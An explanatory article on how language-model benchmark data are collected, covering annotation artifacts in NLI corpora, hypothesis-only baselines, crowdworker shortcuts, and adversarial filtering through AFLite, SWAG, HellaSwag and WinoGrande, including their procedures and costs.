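# Written rules for annotators and automated filtering as ways to collect unbiased benchmark data for language models

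## Annotation artifacts and the ways benchmark data are collected

A benchmark is a fixed set of test examples with agreed answers and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) distinguish a benchmark from the task it is meant to measure. A task is a language skill, such as answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. A benchmark tests that skill on one sample of text with one measure, most often accuracy, the percentage of examples a model gets right. Bowman and Dahl see no general way to prove that a benchmark measures its task. Whether it does depends heavily on who wrote the examples and how.

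The people who write examples for language understanding benchmarks have mostly been crowdworkers, non-experts who earn a small fee per task, usually through a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. According to Bowman and Dahl, the alternatives are poorly suited to the purpose. Ordinary text seldom comes in the form a test requires, such as a passage with a question that checks whether a reader understood it. Experts can write such examples, but it is hard to get a large and varied set from them, and they tend to focus on phenomena their field already studies. Crowdworkers cost less, and short instructions leave them free to write what occurs to them.

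### Natural language inference and its standard protocol

The best-known case is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a first sentence, the premise, entails a second sentence, the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. One premise from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) reads "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Three hypotheses go with it:

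- "There are at least three people on a loading dock" has the label entailment. If the premise is true, this must be true as well.
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" is neutral. Perhaps she is, but the premise gives no reason for the sale.
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" is a contradiction, since she is selling them.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI because the existing NLI collections were too small to train neural networks. The sets from the main research competition on the task held fewer than a thousand examples each. SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs, collected from about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker read a photo's caption without seeing the photo, then wrote one caption that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true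 and one that was definitely false.

Sentence pairs in earlier collections often left it unclear whether both sentences described the same event. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one sentence is about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other is about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if they are about the same boat. Using photo captions solved this problem because both sentences in a pair referred to a single photo, so workers could safely assume that they described the same scene.

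The protocol also saves work, because the worker supplies the label along with the sentence and the three labels come out in equal numbers. To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues sent about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each. A pair received a final label if at least three of the five people, including the writer, agreed on it. About 98% of the checked pairs received one, and all five people agreed on 58%. After finding random guesses in an early batch of these checks, the researchers restricted the job to about 30 trusted workers.

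Photo captions describe only visible scenes, in short, simple sentences. So Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the SNLI protocol with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone conversations. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 433,000 pairs from 387 writers. Workers agreed with one another about as often as on SNLI, but the new corpus was harder for machines. ESIM, a strong model of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI and 72.2% on MNLI.

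Both corpora therefore met the usual standards. But checking pairs one at a time cannot reveal a fault that exists only across thousands of pairs.

### Clues in the hypotheses

In 2018 two groups trained models on the hypotheses alone. With the premise missing, a model should do no better than a rule that always answers with the commonest label, which is right about a third of the time. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, took InferSent, a neural NLI model, and removed its access to the premise. The percentages of hypotheses that each classified correctly were far above chance:

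| Test data | Commonest label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

A partial-input test involves training a model on only part of each example to see whether that part is enough to predict the label. Gururangan and colleagues used the term "annotation artifacts" for the accidental patterns in the data that make this possible.

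To find the patterns, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information of each word and label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))], which is high when the two occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. Entailed hypotheses were associated with general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", and neutral ones with modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" and with reasons introduced by "because". Contradictions were associated with "nobody", "no" and "sleeping", and also with "cat", probably because so many of the photos described in the premises showed dogs. Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. In the SNLI hypotheses they counted, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. Length was also a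 clue, since the median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Even the most telling words are fairly rare, so no single word accounts for much of the data, but there are enough of these clues that they add up.

Such clues inflate scores because annotators wrote the training and test examples under the same protocol and with largely the same habits. A model that has learned to answer "contradiction" whenever "nobody" appears will be right on the test set for the same reason as in training, and its score will look like skill at inference. Gururangan and colleagues tried to measure the effect by splitting each test set into the examples their hypothesis-only classifier got right (the easy part) and those it got wrong (the hard part). The best of the three full NLI models they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part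 and 72.7% on the hard part. On the same-genre part of MNLI, its scores were 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%.

These gaps are large, but artifacts may not explain all of the difference. The hard part may also contain more examples that are inherently difficult or have doubtful labels. An accuracy of 72.7% is still more than twice what guessing would yield, so the model did make some use of the premise. The split also doesn't make the dataset easy to repair. If someone deletes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a clue to those labels instead.

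A high score on the partial-input test also needs interpretation. Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten NLI datasets, and on six their model did better than always choosing the most common label. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to order. On another dataset, which researchers had converted automatically from an older resource, the model could predict from the hypothesis alone that "Experts were sentient" was true and "The campaign was sentient" was false. These predictions draw on knowledge of the world, which is hardly a defect of the data, but they mean that the example does not test inference from a premise.

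The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the test is still in use. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an NLI benchmark on Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% of random guessing, and treats them as evidence against simple artifacts. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A model that gives the same answer to nearly everything can score below a third even when the sentences contain clues to the right answer.

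For multiple-choice questions, the equivalent test is to show a model the answer options without the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which, in 11 of 12 cases, models given only the options beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer items from popular benchmarks without seeing the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that large models still draw on information in the options, so they did significantly better when they could reason over a list of options than when they had to answer freely.

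### Why writers fall into patterns

The simplest explanation is that people who must write many sentences find a recipe and keep to it. Gururangan and colleagues inferred several recipes from the data: replace "dog" with "animal" for an entailment, add a purpose for a neutral sentence, and negate something or say the person is asleep for a contradiction. Some of these may come from the sample sentences in the instructions. Poliak and colleagues note that the protocol did not guide workers towards less obvious examples or reward them for writing any.

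Annotators' recipes for writing examples bias a dataset more when few people write it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three datasets that recorded who wrote each example. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one of 84 writers had produced 24% of the examples. The accuracy of BERT, a standard language model of the time, rose from 52.2% to 56.4% when its input identified each question's writer. When BERT was tested on questions from writers absent from the training data, its accuracy fell in all five trials, by as much as 23 points compared with a random split. Accuracy on MNLI was much less affected, and the paper suggests that this is because MNLI is larger and its examples are spread more evenly across writers.

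Paying by the piece has a similar effect, since a worker on a fixed fee per sentence earns more per hour by writing faster. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, attribute crowdworkers' reliance on a few strategies to speed. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that platforms which cut work into tasks of a few seconds reduce workers' interest in the work itself, so that workers come to optimise for efficiency. The researchers accept that higher pay can raise effort, but doubt that it sustains quality. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from outside data collection, such as a 1973 experiment in which preschool children who expected a reward for drawing later drew less of their own accord.

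Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) provide more direct evidence in *Cascading Biases*. They collected 1,225 reading questions from 73 crowdworkers and logged the workers' keystrokes and working time. They looked for signs of mental shortcuts: spending little time, copying text from the passage, reusing phrasing across questions and typing the correct answer first. These signs correlated moderately with the workers' results on puzzles in which the quick answer is wrong. Models given only part of the input were correct more often on questions from workers who took shortcuts than on those from other workers. The instructions asked for challenging questions that nobody could answer from the question or the passage alone, but a model without access to the question picked the right one of four options 59.5% of the time.

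Mental load is the least settled of the explanations. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) argue in *WinoGrande* that writing pairs of nearly identical sentences from scratch is so taxing that workers repeat themselves without noticing. Malaviya and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found no significant link between shortcuts and the length of the passage, the density of names in it or the number of questions a worker had already written. These are rough measures of mental load, and reading questions may be easier to write than paired sentences. Still, the evidence that some people rely on shortcuts more than others is stronger than the evidence that hard tasks cause people to use them.

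### Four ways of collecting data

For SNLI and MNLI, people wrote examples by following annotation instructions. Designers try to improve the results of this method through stricter rules, training, qualification tests or expert feedback. QuAIL, a reading benchmark that *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (2021) describes, required workers to write nine specific types of question. Despite criticism, the method is still used, partly because there is no better alternative. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compared it, on the same budget, with two protocols in which workers did not write the sentences, and the hand-written sentences made better training data.

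Adversarial filtering starts with a pool of candidate examples and removes or replaces those that are easy for a chosen model, called the adversary model. The approach is attractive because nobody has to know beforehand what the clues are. Sakaguchi and colleagues' AFLite algorithm repeatedly deletes the examples that simple classifiers predict most reliably.

In adversarial data collection, a person writes an example and a model answers it at once. The writer earns a reward, or can submit the example at all, only if the model gets it wrong. Writers can therefore adjust to the model as they go, which a filter applied afterwards does not allow. Bowman and Dahl class this method as a kind of adversarial filtering. Like automated filtering, it may produce data that reflect the quirks of one model.

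Language models can write benchmark examples, with or without people checking the results. For the NLI dataset WANLI, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3 small groups of MNLI pairs that called for similar reasoning and had it write more of the same kind. A filter discarded half the output, and two crowdworkers then reviewed and labelled each remaining pair. *RankJudge* (2026) generates a benchmark for models that grade conversations, with no human annotation during construction. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, found that 47.5% of those it reviewed used synthetic examples to increase their size.

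### Cost, scale and the other yardsticks

Cost here means the money a designer spends per usable example, including money spent on examples that are later discarded. For NLI, Bowman and Dahl estimate that writing an example takes at least one minute and labelling it once takes at least 45 seconds. Even at those minimum times, 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour, most of it for labelling.

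The number of examples a benchmark needs, or its scale, depends on how good the models are. A few thousand examples are usually enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81% accuracy, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many.

Diversity is the range of words, constructions, topics and kinds of reasoning in the data. Any of the four methods can reduce it, either because a few writers' habits shape the data or because a filter removes everything the adversary already handles well.

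It can be hard to judge whether a label is correct. Validation, in which other people answer or label each example, catches careless mistakes, and pilot work can fix vague instructions, but competent readers still sometimes disagree. For example, Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would probably say it doesn't, though some regulators have classified burritos as sandwiches.

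Difficulty is best measured by the human-model gap, which is human accuracy minus model accuracy on the same examples. A low model score alone is weak evidence of difficulty, because a model will also score poorly on examples with wrong labels. *RankJudge* removes the hardest 5% of its pairs because a human audit indicated that they were disproportionately likely to be mislabeled.

Using one model, the adversary, to decide which examples stay in a benchmark can make comparisons with other models unfair. Suppose the adversary gets 20 of every 100 candidates wrong and the benchmark keeps only those 20, so the adversary scores zero. A rival that also gets 20 in 100 wrong, but whose errors are unrelated to the adversary's, would miss about four of the 20 and score 80%. The two models are equally accurate on the original candidates, but their benchmark scores differ by 80 points. Bowman and Dahl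 worry about the effect on research, because a developer could climb the ranking by building a model that makes different mistakes from the adversary's without making fewer.

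## One benchmark built with both methods: the procedure and the cost of WinoGrande

Sakaguchi and colleagues built WinoGrande, a 2019 benchmark of commonsense reasoning, using written rules and then automated filtering. They wanted a larger and harder version of a test that experts had written by hand. They had crowdworkers write questions to a strict specification, had other workers check them, and then ran the AFLite algorithm on the questions that remained. They also published how many questions were left after each step and what they paid the workers.

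### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The older test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, tests whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. It is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a sentence about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" fear violence or, in another version, because "they" advocate it. In the best-known item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the test-taker has to say whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big".

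Every item comes from a pair of twin sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference reverses the answer. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. The twin rule is meant to make clues in the sentence structure useless. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one twin and wrong about the other, so its expected score is 50%, the same as guessing.

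The special word can still be a clue by itself, so Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern add further conditions in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. They reject a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant and a program could ignore the rest of the sentence. They also reject one in which a race car zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in ordinary text. They replace the race car with a delivery truck. An item is "Google-proof" if no obvious statistical test on a large body of text gives the answer. People should still find the answer so easily that they don't notice the ambiguity.

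Levesque and colleagues did not expect the writing to be much of a problem, estimating that about 100 examples would take one or two weeks. They did not plan yearly competitions with large training sets. Ernest Davis, one of the three, wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, report that he could reliably produce three pairs an hour and almost never more. With contributions from a few others, the public collection grew to 150 pairs. The most commonly used version has 273 individual sentences.

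Writing thousands of twin sentences proved impractical because the conditions conflict. Both twins must sound natural, be easy to understand and not be solvable by word association, yet the writer can change only a word or two. English usage also favours certain referents for a pronoun, regardless of the intended meaning. Many promising first sentences therefore have no workable twin. In "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite worthless", "them" refers to the books, and replacing "worthless" with "foolish" makes it refer to the mistakes. But "foolish mistake" is a common phrase, so word association gives the answer, and Kocijan and colleagues found no way to avoid this. Levesque and colleagues describe a similar failure. If Frank is jealous when Bill says that he was the winner, "he" is clearly Bill, but if Frank is pleased, "he" could be either of them.

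The difficulty became pressing when Nuance Communications offered to sponsor a regular competition. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, describe writing the problems as "difficult, requiring creativity and inspiration" and too much of a burden to repeat every year or two. For the first round they chose ambiguous pronouns from novels, essays and news stories, which are easier to find but have no twins. The competition took place only once, in 2016, and the best of six systems got 58% of 60 such problems right.

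Whether 273 sentences are too few depends on the purpose. Critics calculated that if ten classifiers guess at random, the best has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55%. Kocijan and colleagues reply that the test had to separate people, who score around 95%, from machines that scored little better than 50%, and that 100 items are plenty for this. Their reply is sound for that purpose, but by 2019 language models were scoring around 90% on versions of the test. Researchers then needed to know whether the models had acquired common sense or were using clues in the sentences. Simple word associations are enough to answer 37 of the 273 sentences (13.6%). In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs to be repaired, which people say of roofs much more often than of trees.

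### Rules for the crowd

The WinoGrande team wanted questions by the ten thousand and so turned to Mechanical Turk. To keep the workers from repeating themselves, Sakaguchi and colleagues used an idea from psychology, creativity from constraints, according to which suitable restrictions help people come up with ideas. The instructions contained these rules:

- **Anchor word.** Each worker received a random article from the how-to website WikiHow, picked a word from it at random and used that word in both twins. Function words such as "the" or "it" did not count.
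- **Length and overlap.** Each sentence had to have between 15 and 30 words, and the twins had to share at least 70% of their words.
- **Subject.** A pair was either about two people of the same gender with contrasting attributes, emotions or social roles, or about two objects with contrasting properties, uses or locations.
- **No word association.** The words near the pronoun were not to give the answer away.

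Each finished question has a blank in place of the pronoun, and the solver chooses which of two names or nouns fills it. Only workers with at least 5,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate could take part.

The anchor word is the most original of these rules because it affects the variety of the whole dataset, not just the form of one question. Sakaguchi and colleagues say it drastically improved workers' creativity and range of topics in pilot experiments. They give no figures, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or whether the other rules contributed to it.

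The workers wrote 77,000 questions, or about 38,000 pairs. Three other workers then answered each question. A question counted as valid if most of the three chose the intended answer, they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible than the other, and the words around the pronoun were not enough to answer it. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about 53,000 questions (68%) passed.

Experienced workers with precise instructions therefore wrote some 24,000 questions that other workers rejected. The published record does not break the rejections down by cause, so the usual fault, whether a forbidden association or an unclear sentence, cannot be known from it. Either way, the rules were not enough without a check. That check, like the one for SNLI, could not reveal writing habits repeated across thousands of questions.

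### How AFLite works

AFLite, which deletes the questions that simple classifiers predict most reliably, is meant to deal with those habits. For WinoGrande the procedure was as follows:

1. Sakaguchi and colleagues took 6,000 of the 53,000 valid questions and used them to fine-tune RoBERTa, a strong language model of the time, with 5,000 for training and 1,000 for checking its progress. They then discarded these questions.
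2. The tuned model turned each of the remaining 47,000 questions into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
3. The algorithm drew 10,000 questions at random and trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict from the embedding which option was correct. This classifier then predicted the answers to all the questions outside the draw.
4. The algorithm repeated step 3 with new random draws until it had trained 64 classifiers.
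5. Each question received a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of predictions made for it.
6. The algorithm deleted the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75, and went back to step 3 with the smaller set. It stopped when fewer than 500 questions reached the threshold, and it would also have stopped if the set had shrunk to 10,000.

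On the first pass, each classifier trains on 10,000 of the 47,000 questions, so about 50 of the 64 classifiers do not train on a given question. Suppose 42 of those 50 predict its answer correctly. Its score is 42/50 = 0.84, and the algorithm may delete it. That happens on this pass only if the question is among the 500 highest scorers, but it could also be deleted on a later pass. If only 30 of the 50 are right, the score is 0.60 and the question stays. Guessing between two options would produce a score of about 0.5.

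The score is based on the idea that a classifier can repeatedly answer an unseen question correctly only if the question resembles others with the same answer. The classifier is too simple to work out whether a trophy fits in a suitcase. But the embeddings come from a powerful model that may represent some of the meaning as well as the clues, so a question can also score high because it is easy. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, a longer study of AFLite by an overlapping team, that the method may delete genuinely easy examples along with the biased ones.

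The same study explains what the algorithm approximates. Let S be a set of examples, Φ the embeddings and M a family of classifiers. The representation bias R(Φ, S, M) is the accuracy to expect when a classifier from M trains on a random part of S and predicts the labels of the rest. The ideal filter would search the full dataset D for the subset of at least n examples with the least bias:

argmin R(Φ, S, M), over all S ⊂ D with |S| ≥ n

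This search is infeasible because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the size of D. But Le Bras and colleagues show that R can be rewritten as a sum with one term per example, each proportional to how reliably classifiers predict that example when it is not in their training data. It therefore makes sense to delete the examples with the largest terms. This solution is only approximate, since every deletion changes the classifiers and therefore the scores of the remaining examples. AFLite therefore deletes a slice at a time and rescores the remaining examples after each deletion.

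Le Bras and colleagues tested whether AFLite finds clues by running it on artificial data in which they had planted some. They arranged points in concentric circles, so that no straight line could separate the two classes, and then gave 75% of the points extra features that revealed the class to a linear model. AFLite removed many of these points. Afterwards a linear model could no longer do the task, but a more flexible model still could. This is the intended result, though the planted clues were exactly the kind that linear classifiers detect.

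Cutting WinoGrande from 47,000 questions to 12,282, 500 at a time, takes about 70 passes and 4,500 classifiers. Since the final set is larger than 10,000, the algorithm must have stopped because too few questions still scored at least 0.75. In the last passes, each classifier trained on 10,000 of about 12,500 questions, which left only about 13 predictions per question, down from about 50 in the first pass. Scores based on 13 predictions are much less precise, so chance had more influence on which questions the filter removed in the last passes than in the first.

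### What the filter changed

Sakaguchi and colleagues compared AFLite with two alternatives that need less computation. The first deleted questions at random, to test whether a smaller dataset is less biased simply because it is smaller. The second used pointwise mutual information, the word statistic that Gururangan and colleagues had applied to NLI data. For each sentence in a twin pair, it added up the association between each word and the label "option 1", then kept only the pairs whose totals were close.

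To measure the result, the researchers reduced RoBERTa's embeddings to the single dimension along which they varied most. They compared the questions whose answer was option 1 with those whose answer was option 2 using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero if they are identical.

| Version of the dataset | Divergence between the two labels |
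|---|---|
| All questions | 2.53 |
| After random deletion | 2.51 |
| After filtering by word statistics | 2.42 |
| After AFLite | 0.12 |

Word statistics may have achieved so little because the twins share most of their words. Shared words cancel out in the subtraction, so only the few that differ can affect the filter. Sakaguchi and colleagues tried several variants of the statistic and got much the same result.

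The drop to 0.12 is unsurprising, because AFLite had just deleted the questions whose answers were easiest to predict from these same embeddings. It shows that the algorithm worked as designed for RoBERTa, but the remaining questions might still contain clues that another model could use. A partial-input test is better evidence. BERT and RoBERTa, trained on only the words next to the blank and those after it, scored 51.9% and 50.0% on the filtered test set, where guessing gives 50%. However, the researchers report no such scores for the unfiltered questions, so these results could be partly due to the rule against word association and the people who enforced it.

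The most interesting deletions are pairs that followed the rules but still contained a clue to the answer. In one, a monkey loves to play with balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting or, in the twin, dull. In another, William can manage only beginners' climbing walls and Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak or very strong. Balls are no more exciting than blocks, and neither name is associated with weakness, but the positive word belongs with the positive half of the sentence and the negative word with the negative half. A model that matches positive with positive and negative with negative would solve all such questions without knowing anything about monkeys or climbing. That method doesn't help with one of the surviving pairs, in which two boys wake at 9:00 and 6:00 and the model must decide which of them had less time to get ready for school.

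The instructions may even have encouraged the pattern by asking for people with contrasting attributes and emotions. It is unclear how common the pattern was, because Sakaguchi and colleagues show two pairs and don't count the rest. It is also debatable whether the pattern is a defect. People get excited about things they love to play with, so a reader who answers the monkey question this way is using common sense. But if thousands of questions call for the same piece of common sense, the score of a model that has learned only that piece will greatly overstate how much common sense it has.

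The AFLite filter scores each question separately, so it often deletes one twin and keeps the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimate that about a third of the questions in the filtered set have lost their twin, while Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. For those questions, the twin rule no longer guarantees that a habit such as choosing the nearer noun will score 50%. Kocijan and colleagues also found that word association still solves some sentences in the filtered set.

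Sakaguchi and colleagues divided the 12,282 filtered questions into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development and 1,767 for testing. They also released the 31,690 deleted questions as extra training data, for a total of 43,972. RoBERTa, the best model in the paper, scored 79.1% on the filtered test set after training on all 40,938 training questions, while people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa trained on only the 9,248 filtered questions, it did no better than chance. It scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions drawn at random from the full training data, so the smaller training set does not explain the drop.

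All the test questions had passed the AFLite filter, yet training on data made up mostly of questions it had deleted raised accuracy on the test questions by about 25 points. This casts doubt on the idea that AFLite removes only clues, because the deleted questions may teach something real about the task. But the test questions may instead still contain weaker versions of the clues in the deleted questions, and the results fit either explanation.

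### The forerunner: SWAG and HellaSwag

AFLite is a lighter version of adversarial filtering, which *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced to build a benchmark of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next. Each question begins with a video caption and the opening of the following one, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The correct ending is the rest of the real caption, in which she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The three wrong endings are machine-written.

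Zellers and colleagues had a language model generate 1,023 wrong endings for each caption, and the algorithm searched for the nine that were hardest to tell from the real one. In each round, it trained a classifier on a random 80% of the captions. For each caption in the other 20%, it replaced two wrong endings that the classifier had rated below the real one with others from the pool that the classifier rated higher. It repeated this with new random splits until the results settled. The classifier combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, such as sentence length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from around 60% to near chance.

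In the last step, Mechanical Turk workers saw the caption with the real ending and five of the nine machine-written ones. They rated each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish and picked the best two. The real ending was among those two 73.7% of the time, and it went into the benchmark as the correct answer only in those cases. The researchers dropped machine-written endings that a worker had called gibberish or preferred to the real one.

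People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, and the best model tested scored 59.2%. Soon afterwards BERT passed 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated why in *Hella Swag*. When they hid the captions and showed BERT only the four endings, it still picked the real one 74.8% of the time. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, it scored 60.4%. BERT was mostly recognising machine-written text from differences that the simple models in the original filter could not detect. A better filter alone would not have removed those differences. When the researchers refiltered a set of SWAG's machine-written endings with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75%. With endings from GPT, a newer language model, it fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

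HellaSwag used GPT to write the endings and the largest version of BERT to filter them. The researchers also lengthened the text, because longer endings give a generator more chances to write something absurd. They took contexts of up to three sentences from WikiHow and chose endings of two sentences. With three, BERT identified the machine-written endings too easily, and with one, people had less evidence to judge by. They also reused some of SWAG's video captions, which needed much more human attention. At first people chose the right ending for only 60% of them, since a filter that looks for endings a model mistakes for real ones will also find some that make perfect sense. Over several rounds, workers marked the wrong endings that seemed realistic and the researchers replaced them, until people reached 94%. BERT's accuracy also rose during these rounds, so the replacements removed some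 of the difficulty that filtering had added. The final 70,000 questions are the ones on which workers agreed most. People scored 95.6% on the test set and BERT 47.3%.

Sakaguchi and colleagues had two objections to this method. A benchmark that contains machine-written text may test whether a model can recognise such text, as happened with SWAG. The filter also has to retrain its classifier from scratch in every round, which takes an enormous amount of computation if the classifier is as large as BERT. Le Bras and colleagues add that designers must first find a way to produce variants of each example, which is simple for story endings but not for every task. AFLite needs no variants, adds no machine-written text and runs the large model over the data only once.

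AFLite saves computing but loses data, because it can only delete sentences. SWAG's filter discarded more than a hundred wrong endings for each one it kept, but a machine had written those endings at almost no cost, whereas people had been paid to write the sentences AFLite deleted.

### What the questions cost

Sakaguchi and colleagues paid $0.40 for each pair of twins and $0.03 for each validation. For 38,500 pairs the writing comes to $15,400. Three validations for each of 77,000 questions come to $6,930. The total is $22,330, not counting the platform's fees, the pilot experiments, computing or the researchers' own time. The price of a question depends on the stage at which one counts:

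| Stage | Questions left | Workers' pay per question left |
|---|---|---|
| Written | 77,000 | $0.29 |
| Passed validation | 53,000 | $0.42 |
| Available to AFLite | 47,000 | $0.48 |
| Kept by AFLite | 12,282 | $1.82 |

Filtering thus raised the cost of each remaining question to more than four times what it was after validation. The increase is smaller if the 31,000 deleted questions also count as useful, since the pay then comes to about $0.51 for each of the 43,972 released questions. If only the 1,767 test questions count, the pay is $12.64 each. A designer who wanted only a test set could not have saved much by collecting fewer questions, because each of AFLite's classifiers needed 10,000 questions to train on.

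SWAG cost almost the same in total, $23,000, but has nine times as many questions as AFLite left in WinoGrande, at an average of 20 cents each. Its correct endings already existed and a machine wrote the wrong ones, so workers only had to judge the endings. Not paying people to write was the largest saving compared with WinoGrande, but it also let in the machine-text clues.

For *WinoFlexi*, Isaak and Michael (2019) built a crowdsourcing site to collect Winograd pairs with more supervision than WinoGrande and no filter. Workers had to solve sample questions before writing their own, faced occasional test questions and could earn bonuses. They received $1 for each pair. In a week, 50 workers wrote 165 pairs, of which 135 were valid by the project's own standard. The total cost was $258, or about $1.91 per valid pair, compared with $0.84 in WinoGrande. Kocijan and colleagues later reviewed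 the same collection and accepted only 84 pairs, which raises the cost to $3.07 per valid pair. A stricter review might also have reduced the number of valid questions in WinoGrande, so part of the cost difference may come from how carefully the questions were checked.

In theory, expert work is more feasible than the history of the Winograd Schema Challenge suggests. AFLite kept the equivalent of 6,141 pairs. At Davis's rate of three pairs an hour, one expert would need about 2,050 hours to write that many, roughly a year of full-time work, and the WinoGrande budget would pay about $11 an hour. But Davis kept up his rate for an hour a day over one month, and he was slower when he wrote another 60 pairs in 2015. Nobody has shown that a person could keep inventing varied pairs at this rate for a year.

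Crowdsourcing cost little largely because the pay rates were based on very fast work. To earn $15 an hour at $0.40 a pair, a worker has to finish a pair every 96 seconds, including the anchor word, the overlap and the search for a twin that reverses the answer. Davis, who knew the rules very well, took about 20 minutes. At the same hourly wage, a validator would have about seven seconds to read a question, answer it and judge whether it was ambiguous or gave away its answer. Bowman and Dahl assume that labeling an NLI example takes at least 45 seconds. At 45 seconds per label and $15 an hour, validating WinoGrande's 77,000 questions would have cost about $43,300, nearly twice what Sakaguchi and colleagues paid for writing and validation together.

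## Theoretical arguments about what rules and filtering can achieve

The WinoGrande team ran their filter until few of the remaining questions were easy to predict. Whether this produces a better test depends on what "easy to predict" means, whether being easy to predict is a fault in a question, and what else the filter removes along with those questions. Researchers have argued about these points since 2020, and most of the arguments apply to any filter.

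### What a filter guarantees

AFLite tries to minimise representation bias, as defined by Le Bras and colleagues. With random splits of a fixed size, this is the average chance that a classifier trained without an example predicts its label correctly. Three examples with chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have a representation bias of 0.6. AFLite only approximates the subset with the lowest bias, and the derivation gives no bound on how far off the result may be. It never puts an example back, even if later deletions would have made it harmless.

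A more serious limitation is that R has a value only for a particular Φ and M. A low value means that certain simple classifiers cannot predict the labels from certain features, but another model may still be able to. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with features from three models of increasing strength, ESIM, BERT and RoBERTa. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original data and 78.9%, 71.4% and 62.6% on the three filtered versions. Le Bras and colleagues point out that filtering with features from even a weak model made the data much harder for a strong one. But RoBERTa's score also varied by 16 points depending on which model supplied the features.

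*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* filtered questions from a judicial examination until the filtering model, shown only the answer options, got 20.4% right, which is below chance. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still got 51.5% of the surviving questions right from the options alone. A rule about format did better in LEXam, another legal benchmark, where every option is a short reference to statements in the question, such as "i and iii", and the options-only test gave chance results. Such options contain almost nothing to reason from, so the rule should also work against future models, but only some tasks allow options of this kind.

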